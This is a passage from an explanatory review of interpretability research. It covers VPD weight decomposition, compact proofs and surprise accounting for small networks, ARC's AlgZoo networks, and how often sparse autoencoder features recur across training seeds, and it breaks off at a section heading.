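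The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features scored 10% on this measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaces nearly the whole model, so its figures compare well. They may understate how well VPD does, since the original model trained on nearly 800 tokens per weight. Progress is usually slow that late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large share of the training computation.

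Robustness is a bigger concern. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence, the number of extra nats per token needed to encode the original model's predictions using the altered model's. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore severely degrades the output, and the guarantee that explanations can be combined holds only approximately. The researchers suggest that it may be enough to survive the ablations someone would realistically want to make.

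### Transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on this model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. At equal numbers of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output. This held for three ways of counting parts, including one that counts the numbers they contain. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, and it no longer did better when the transcoders were trained on that output too. With 16 active features per layer, the best of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

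Those transcoders had trained on the original model's activations at every layer. When they received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did worse when given the original ones. VPD's loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every set-up. VPD was more stable in this comparison, but it didn't give a shorter description at equal loss when the training goals matched.

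VPD also splits attention layers, whereas the attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* copy attention patterns from the model. In layer 1, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing others had little effect.

### More capacity and other seeds

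Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to VPD over an eightfold range, and the number in use (active at least once per million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders used nearly all of their dictionaries at both 4,000 and 32,000 features. If VPD split features as SAEs do, it should use more subcomponents when given more, so this is good evidence that the number it uses does not depend on the number available.

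They also looked for subcomponents in a small decomposition that had several matches in a large one. Only 2.7% did, compared with 57% of features in the per-layer transcoders. This result is harder to interpret because many subcomponents may have had no match at all. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions, and even the best matches between two VPD runs of the same size average less than that.

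The average comes from a test with five seeds. For each subcomponent in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar one in another and averaged the similarities:

| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 to 0.81 |

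Before training, the read and write directions score 0.13 and whole subcomponents 0.01, so the runs have something in common. An average can't show whether a few subcomponents recur almost exactly or all of them recur loosely. Either way, the decompositions from two runs differ substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If they are right, the roughly constant number of subcomponents is better supported than the identity of any one of them.

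### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicts "her". Without adversarial ablation, six subcomponents were enough. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the attention in layer 3. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

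This short description is incomplete because the six subcomponents can produce the answer but don't suppress the computations that favour other words. On their own, they still work when "lady" replaces "princess", and they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when a search chose which of the remaining subcomponents to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

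With adversarial ablation included, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents. At 13 bits each, naming them takes about 2,000 bits instead of 80. The probability under attack was 0.443, still below the model's own. On a prompt about closing an angle bracket, the circuit grew from 14 to 158 subcomponents.

The result is an example of Drori's worry that a pruned circuit can solve a task in a way the full model doesn't. The larger circuit isn't free of this problem either, because the search rewarded the right answer instead of the model's own probability. With only its 150 parts running, "her" gets a probability of 1.000. The explanation is also incomplete, since Bushnaq and colleagues traced the two strongest pathways and didn't try to understand the rest.

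The same analysis for "The prince lost" found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions. When the princess prompt was run with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt's small circuit, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does only one thing, changing its write direction should change that behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

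For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small adjustments to the same weight matrix, to produce the same change as the hand edit. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both within 20 tokens of the emoticons and across the whole data set. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more across the whole data set. The hand edit shows that the read and write directions mean roughly what the researchers thought, but conventional training worked better when enough examples were available. They acknowledge that they chose a favourable case.

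### Grouping subcomponents by description length

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, whereas a mechanism may involve several. VPD can therefore merge subcomponents into larger components, choosing the grouping that minimises

Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rᵢ),

where k is the number of components, sᵢ the number of tokens that need component i, and rᵢ its number of subcomponents. The logarithm is the cost of naming a component to someone who has the dictionary. The other term stands for the cost of sending its contents to someone who doesn't.

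Suppose two subcomponents in a dictionary of 10,000 are each needed on 100 tokens, and both are needed on 90 of those. Merging them saves 90 names, or about 1,196 bits. But on 20 tokens the reader gets a subcomponent that isn't needed, which adds 20α bits. Merging therefore lowers the total if α is below 60. If only 50 tokens are shared, α must be below 6.6.

The outcome depends heavily on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune carefully. If α were literally the number of bits in a subcomponent, it would be at least 24,576 at 16 bits per number, and two equally common subcomponents would have to be active together more than 99.9% of the time before merging them shortened the code. So α represents how much a reader minds looking at extra parts, and the grouping isn't simply the shortest code. The method also doesn't account for parts that work together at different token positions. Bushnaq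 and colleagues rarely used the groups, because they found most single subcomponents interpretable already.

### Few weights and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the active weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and no reason to think that low rank and infrequent use are the best substitutes for one.

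The gap comes from the nonlinear steps. Suppose one subcomponent contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −3. With a ReLU, the neuron outputs 2 for the first alone and 0 for the second alone, but both together give 0 rather than 2. A list of active subcomponents doesn't include such interactions, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the list. A preliminary measurement in the VPD model suggests that many of the strong interactions occur within groups or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. That would make the problem more manageable, but the measure is crude and doesn't capture effects on the output.

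VPD's attribution graphs are incomplete for the same reason. They record how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output.

Finding the subcomponents also takes a lot of computation. With the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model, not counting the repeated runs of the ablated model. Anyone who wants to know which subcomponents matter on a new text needs this network, though a receiver can read an existing description without it.

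Nearly all the evidence for VPD comes from its developers and from this one model, which is about half the size of the smallest GPT-2. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network and perhaps more steps of adversarial search. They suggest decomposing a model on only one kind of data, which might take much less compute but would leave out the subcomponents that other inputs need.

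## Proofs and surprise accounting as measures of a whole explanation

Compact proofs and surprise accounting test how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, which a list of active weights or a circuit diagram doesn't show. Both measure how well the explanation accounts for a stated fact, such as the model's accuracy. Compact proofs use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the accuracy. Surprise accounting measures, in bits, how much coincidence is needed for the explanation to hold and the fact to be true. Researchers have used both methods only on very small models. The largest network that the developers of surprise accounting believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

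### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP, and the sizes they give imply 8,320 weights. They trained it from 151 seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

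The explanation is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, so 50 gets far more attention than 40. Near ties are harder. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets only 53% of the attention.

To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. They prove that the bound holds for any model with this architecture. If the explanation is wrong about a particular model, the bound still holds but is weaker. Most of a proof's length is the record of running the program, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations.

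The proof has to hold in the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. It resembles VPD's adversarial ablation, but VPD searches for damaging combinations and may miss some, whereas a proof has to cover them all.

### From brute force to shorter proofs

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy and uses no explanation.

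The next proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, if the model answers correctly on 10, 50, 10, 30 and on 20, 50, 20, 30, it also answers correctly on 10, 50, 20, 30. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst possible order for these numbers, though order has little effect on the model's output.

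Sub-cubic proofs consider only two of these numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third, which can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose one part of the model contributes 0 or 10 to a score, depending on the largest number, and another part contributes 10 or 0, so the sum is always 10. Taking the minimum of each part separately gives a lower bound of 0. Moving the second part's average for each largest number into the first part before taking the minimums gives the correct bound of 10. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick".

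They tried 102 proof strategies on each model. These are some of the results, with operations and free numbers rounded to the nearest power of 2:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
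| Quadratic attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

By these estimates, the cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic proof but loses another 25 points. The last two proofs handle the attention scores with a calculation that scales better, but the proofs as a whole don't scale any better, and they save no operations at this size.

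The last column gives what Gross and colleagues call *unexplained dimensionality*, which is how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's assumptions are correct. Brute force needs one number for each of the 64 possible answers on every input, or 2³⁰ in total. The explanations need far fewer, but the model's weights are also a full description and have only 8,320 numbers. The sub-cubic proof leaves about that many numbers free, and the best proof in the table leaves about half as many.

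A proof is also a poor way to measure this model's accuracy, since testing the model on 10,000 random inputs would give its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. A proof is useful because its bound depends on how well the explanation fits. One group of proofs treats the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs in this group of the same length, the bounds were better for models that fit this description more closely, although in the clearest case the measure of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the bound.

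### How small errors add up

The model computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. Their product is almost rank one. Its largest singular value is around 7,800 and the next is around 13, so a rank-one approximation causes only a small error.

An even shorter proof would approximate each matrix separately instead of multiplying the matrices together. Each approximation also has a small error, but Gross and colleagues could not explain why these errors don't reinforce one another, so the proof had to assume that they do. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

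A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have errors of equal size and random sign, the total error is typically √32, or about 5.7, times a single term's error, and at worst 32 times. The worst case is therefore about 5.7 times the typical case after one multiplication and about 180 times after three.

Gross and colleagues call these *compounding structureless errors*, and suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists for why they stay small. If so, proofs will sometimes have to be long even when the main mechanism is simple. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

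### Modular addition and other groups

The model that finds the largest number has no MLP, the part that is usually hard to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a transformer with 512 MLP neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59. Sums wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier research had described what goes into this MLP and what comes out, but had confirmed that description by running the model on every pair of inputs.

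The model represents each number a as cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k. The MLP then has to produce scores that are highest when the candidate answer c equals a + b. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has a characteristic angle φ, which appears doubled in its output weights. Adding up the neurons for one frequency approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

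with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron is like one rectangle in the approximation of the area under a curve. The right-hand side is largest when c = a + b, as required.

This approximation replaces 512 separate neurons with one formula, and existing mathematics can bound its error. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the height of each rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance from its neuron's angle. This bound covers all inputs at once, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons. For the four frequencies in the main model, the bounds on relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70, which is 11 to 16 times the actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05. They are still informative, because a bound below 1 shows that the approximation is not worthless.

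Yip and colleagues trained the model from 151 seeds. In 100 of the trained models, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Those 100 models had 358 combinations of model and frequency. In 82% of these, the real errors were all below 0.1, so the formula describes most of the models, but not all. For the combinations with errors below 0.1, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

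Yip and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier account of this model. It implied that scores should shrink for certain pairs a and b, but a formula without that shrinkage fits the real scores better (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). They traced the difference to a weaker component in each neuron at twice the main frequency, which compensates on pairs where the main mechanism is weak.

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining its elements. Another is the set of all ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how two teams analysed networks trained on such tasks and published explanations that seemed valid but contradicted each other.

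*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares a new explanation with one of the earlier two by turning both into proofs. Each proof builds an idealised model from the explanation and calculates the margin between that model's score for the correct answer and its next highest score. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs on which the margin is larger than this bound. In one example, the new explanation guarantees 100% accuracy and the older one 0%. The new explanation gives a useful guarantee for a majority of the trained models.

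This is a clear advantage for the new explanation, but a bound of 0% doesn't show that the older one is false, because it could be true but too incomplete to support the proof. The older explanation treats neurons as constant on certain subsets of the group, and the paper describes obstacles to making that idea precise enough for a proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* calls compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation. It distinguishes three kinds of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation assumes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The number of operations in a proof differs from all three. A program of a few lines can run for years, so an explanation that is short in bits can have a very long proof.

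### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs can work for large networks. The reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), is that it is hard to prove a *lack* of structure. For example, most people would estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, because there is no apparent reason for any digit to be more common than the others, but nobody has proved it.

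Interpretability researchers who find a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron usually assume that no other neuron cancels the signal. A proof would have to show that none does. ARC proposes making the assumption openly, as part of a *heuristic explanation*, which gives a best estimate based on the structure identified so far and treats everything else as unrelated. If someone later finds a neuron that cancels the signal, the estimate changes.

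Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the model that finds the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimate is much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' bounds are. However, an estimate can be too high, unlike a valid lower bound. ARC hopes to make estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure.

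An estimate also needs a penalty for fitting the answer by adding convenient assumptions. Surprise accounting supplies one:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

The first term in surprise accounting counts the things that had to be true of the network for the explanation to apply. The second is −log₂ of the probability that the explanation gives to the fact being explained. The terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those quantities, both are in bits, so they can be added.

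### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each have seven AND or OR gates. Both halves take the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

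Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs in a row amount to 256 bits of surprise.

The final gate is an OR. It could equally have been an AND, so specifying which takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each input to a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. This pattern holds for 15 pairs, so it adds 15 bits to the explanation. It also means the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them starts at −1 and halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The probability that both halves are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.21875, and the surprise of the outputs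 falls to 91.17 bits.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This holds for seven pairs, so it adds 7 bits. Together, the patterns mean that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR must be TRUE, and no surprise is left.

| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Outputs | Total bits |
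|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All the patterns | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern on its own reduces the total by only 0.08 bits, although it is essential to the full explanation. A search that added one pattern at a time and stopped when the gains became small would probably miss that explanation.

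The best explanation also depends on how many outputs there are to explain, because a longer explanation, like the dictionary in a two-part code, is worthwhile only if it covers enough data. Suppose someone has seen only 40 outputs, all of them TRUE. Noticing the final OR gate brings the total to 1 + 40 × 0.415 = 17.6 bits, which is less than the 23 bits for the full explanation. The full explanation gives the lower total once there are more than about 53 outputs.

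A real network has too many possible inputs to check them all, so the fact to explain would have to come from a sample. An explanation can then support conclusions about inputs outside the sample. For example, someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time could find the 23-bit explanation and conclude that it always outputs TRUE.

### Why this isn't the shortest model of the data

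Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, but it keeps the circuit fixed and explains its behaviour, whereas minimum description length favours the shortest model of the outputs. For the 256 outputs here, that model is "always TRUE". It takes hardly any bits and describes the data perfectly, but it doesn't explain why this particular circuit, with its 15 gates, never outputs FALSE.

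A full description of the circuit takes 45 bits, 15 to specify whether each gate is an AND or an OR and 30 to specify whether each gate input has a NOT. The 23-bit explanation leaves 22 of these open, so it applies equally well to about four million circuits. Knowing all 45 bits doesn't remove the surprise, because the circuit was known from the start and its 256 TRUE outputs still looked like coincidences.

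The totals depend on a *reference class*, the collection of circuits from which this one is assumed to be drawn. Specifying that the final gate is OR takes 1 bit if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely, but 4 bits if all 16 possible functions of two inputs were equally likely. A neural network has no obvious reference class. It could be networks with random weights or networks trained on a different task, and the same feature could be surprising in one class and ordinary in the other. Nobody has found a way to settle this, so the exact totals mean little outside simple examples.

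### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, partly in response to a debate about whether interpretability should aim for full understanding. Under the post's definition, a model is fully understood when its accuracy can be estimated with a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to choose the model. For example, if training finds a network that only one in 1,000 random networks would match, that is about 10 bits of optimisation.

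The three networks that the post examines find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number x at a time and update a list of hidden values h:

new h = ReLU(W · h + w · x).

After the last number, another matrix turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest network takes two numbers as input and has two hidden values and 10 weights. It makes a mistake on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary between input regions. In four regions, it is enough to know which of the two is larger. In the two regions where the inputs can be nearly equal, a₀ and a₁ must also be nearly equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹. The remaining mismatch predicts an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000.

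The surprise totals around 40 bits and comes from three sources. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in magnitude, accounts for 14 bits. Comparing a₀ and a₁ in the four easy regions accounts for 4 bits, and their near-equality in the other two accounts for about 22. ARC considers this a full understanding because 40 bits is plausibly how much optimisation the network needed, but ARC did not measure that amount separately.

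The second network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every region would involve too many coincidences, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their accuracy estimate is about as efficient as testing the network on random inputs. They think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure of this than they were with the first. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

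The third network has 432 weights and 16 hidden values, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers could explain only five of the hidden values. One is approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others involve the largest number when one position is left out, which is useful because leaving out the overall maximum gives the second-largest number. A hand-built network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums gets 99%, but it needs 22 hidden values, and the researchers haven't matched most of the trained network's hidden values to them. The other 11 hidden values have denser connections, and the approximations have errors that nobody has accounted for. The researchers therefore have no good estimate of the accuracy based on the weights, and they challenged others to find one that is as efficient as random testing.

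In response to the challenge, one commenter found that four of the hidden values closely follow a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Martin Keane, found that the network is right 100% of the time if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero. He then worked out which hidden values are zero at each step in this simpler case. Given that pattern, the rest of the calculation is linear, and two or three directions account for most of the variation in the scores.

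Keane's account makes real progress in explaining how the network handles the two largest numbers. But the simplified case leaves out the other eight numbers and has no errors, so the network's 4.7% error rate must come from the influence of those eight. The account also uses a different linear map for each ordered pair of positions, 90 in total. When asked whether he could use it to estimate the network's accuracy, Keane said he was getting close, but the discussion doesn't include an estimate.

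ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random. In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers describes an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output on random inputs by tracking statistics of the activations from layer to layer. To reach the same average error over random weights, it takes less computation than running the network on sampled inputs. Training adds structure that such an estimate would miss. The researcher proposes recording this structure as it forms, probably through compression, but acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

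### When compression makes an explanation shorter

Neither method shows that breaking a network into simpler parts makes it easier for people to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, which a workshop at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML accepted, examines when it does. It defines the length of an explanation as

wiring + parts + interpretation.

The first two terms are the bits needed to describe how the parts connect and what each one computes. The third is the bits needed to relate the parts to concepts a person already has.

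Suppose a model names an animal and its colour, with ten options for each. A single table covering every combination has 100 entries, or 800 bits at 8 bits each. Two separate tables have 20 entries in total, or 160 bits, plus perhaps 20 bits for the wiring. Splitting the table saves 620 bits, so the total gets shorter as long as interpreting two tables instead of one takes fewer than 620 extra bits. The paper calls this condition the *parsimony criterion*, which follows directly from the definition.

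The paper also proves that this total is an upper bound on the shortest possible description of the explanation, because anyone who has the parts, the wiring and the method of interpretation can work out the explanation from them. But lowering an upper bound may not lower the quantity it bounds. If splitting a network reduces the total from 1,000 bits to 700, the shortest description could still have grown from 500 to 600. The abstract's guarantee of "more concise" explanations applies to the total, not to the shortest description.

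Even that guarantee assumes that the code used for the network ranks decompositions by ease of interpretation, so that one with a shorter code is never harder to interpret. Under that assumption, any compression that leaves the network's function unchanged also shortens the total. The guarantee depends mostly on this assumption, which already links compression to interpretability. Choosing such a code is as difficult as choosing a reference class in surprise accounting, and the paper doesn't test whether sparsity or any other common measure ranks decompositions correctly.

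The paper suggests, as a reason for optimism, that a capable network may rely on the same regularities that people use to understand a task. It labels this a conjecture, and its proofs don't depend on it. The paper also cites a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be built from a manageable number of simple functions, each with only a few inputs. Compact wiring is therefore possible in principle, but the theorem doesn't show that a trained network computes the function that way, or that anyone could find the simple functions.

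The paper's standard for accuracy has the problem that Gross and colleagues found. The paper requires the description of each part to be accurate enough to reconstruct that part, and concludes that the reconstructed parts will reproduce the whole. That is true if the reconstructions are exact, but small errors in the parts can compound. For example, if 20 parts form a chain, and each multiplies the incoming error by 1.5 and adds 0.01, the final error is about 66. A limit on the error of each part is therefore not enough without an account of how the errors combine.

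## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

When researchers retrain an SAE on the same activations, changing only the random seed, only some of its features return. In the largest of these tests, on GPT-2, about half of the features returned in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. In other studies, the share that returned ranges from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the kind of SAE, how long it trained and how strictly the study defines a match. A finding that holds for only one training run is weak evidence about the model, although the mismatch between runs doesn't make the description longer.

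### When two features count as the same

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers usually compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions and pair them in one of two ways. *Best-match* pairing matches each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several features share a partner. *One-to-one* pairing gives each feature its own partner and maximizes the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.

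Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. This is well above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given feature. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two features the same. It corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, and even the best scaled copy of one feature leaves out 51% of the other's squared length. Two features that each match a third at 0.7 can be perpendicular to each other.

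The test can also miss an agreement. Suppose one dictionary has four features along four perpendicular axes, and another has these four:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

The new features also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If strengths can be negative, they can represent exactly the same vectors as the old ones. But every cosine between an old feature and a new one is 0.5 or −0.5, so no new feature matches an old one.

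Sparsity often determines which of the two dictionaries an SAE learns. An activation that contains only the first old feature takes one feature to represent in the old dictionary but four in the new one, so training for sparsity favours the old dictionary. But if all four old features are usually active together at varying strengths, both dictionaries need four features per token, and sparsity favours neither.

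The number of features covering a region also affects whether they match between runs. Three directions 120 degrees apart can describe every point on a circle, such as the loop of weekdays in Llama. If a second run produces the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, each feature's best cosine similarity with the other run is 0.5, so none of them match. If both runs instead cover the circle with 18 evenly spaced features, every feature has a neighbour within 10 degrees in the other run, so all of them match at 0.98 or better, however the second set is rotated.

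Because of these problems, some studies also check whether paired features are active on the same tokens, or whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way.

### From two seeds to ninety-six

Paulo and Belrose (2026) made random seeds a prominent concern with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which first appeared in January 2025. They paired features from autoencoders trained with different seeds, once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. In a much smaller Pythia model, with 32,768 features, 42% were shared, and pairing each feature with its best match barely changed that figure. Most pairs were either clearly similar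 or clearly unrelated.

With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. That share was falling slowly as the number of seeds grew, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that doesn't, so some features may never return, however many times training is repeated.

Some of the unshared features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell which passages activated the feature with about 87% accuracy. Yet the feature it was matched with in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

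Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. Older ReLU SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths instead of a fixed number of active features, also overlapped more. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, found over 90% of features shared. Comparisons between published SAEs can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may make features from different layers look more alike.

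Comparing two runs can't distinguish a feature that returns half the time from one that never does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active per token, and each saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one run, they estimated its *reappearance probability*:

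reappearance probability ≈ (other runs with a match of at least 0.7) / 95.

A feature counts as stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it has one in at most 5%. Of the features, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The average match rate was about 75%, so about three quarters of the features match in a typical pair of runs. Reporting only this average would make the same SAEs look more consistent than reporting only the share of stable features. One-to-one pairing gave nearly the same set of matches.

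As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence can therefore distinguish trained from untrained models here, while explanation scores, as Heap and colleagues found, do not. This is good evidence that the stable features depend on something the model learned.

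A feature can return across training runs without being correct. Because absorption shortens the code, an "animal" feature that is wrongly inactive on birds could return in all 96 runs.

### What the unstable features contribute

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that an unstable feature is active on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%. At these rates, about 3 of the 64 features active on a typical token would be unstable and about 38 stable, with the rest in between. Identifying each active feature takes 14 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so the unstable features use only about 60 of the 1,344 bits in the message for a token, though they make up a tenth of the dictionary.

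To test how much the model depends on stable and unstable features, the researchers deleted random sets of each kind from the reconstruction, with four times as many features in the unstable sets. Unstable features activate less often, so this removed about 1.6 times as many activations as deleting the stable sets. Deleting unstable features still had little effect on the explained variance and only a modest effect on the model's loss. Deleting stable features worsened both far more.

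Unstable features also tend to respond to how words are spelled. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%. For example, one unstable feature responds to words starting with "Tro", and one stable feature responds to "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

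Removing the unstable features from the dictionary would therefore lose little of what the SAE explains about GPT-2 in general, but this is less reassuring for someone studying one of those features.

### Crowded features return more often

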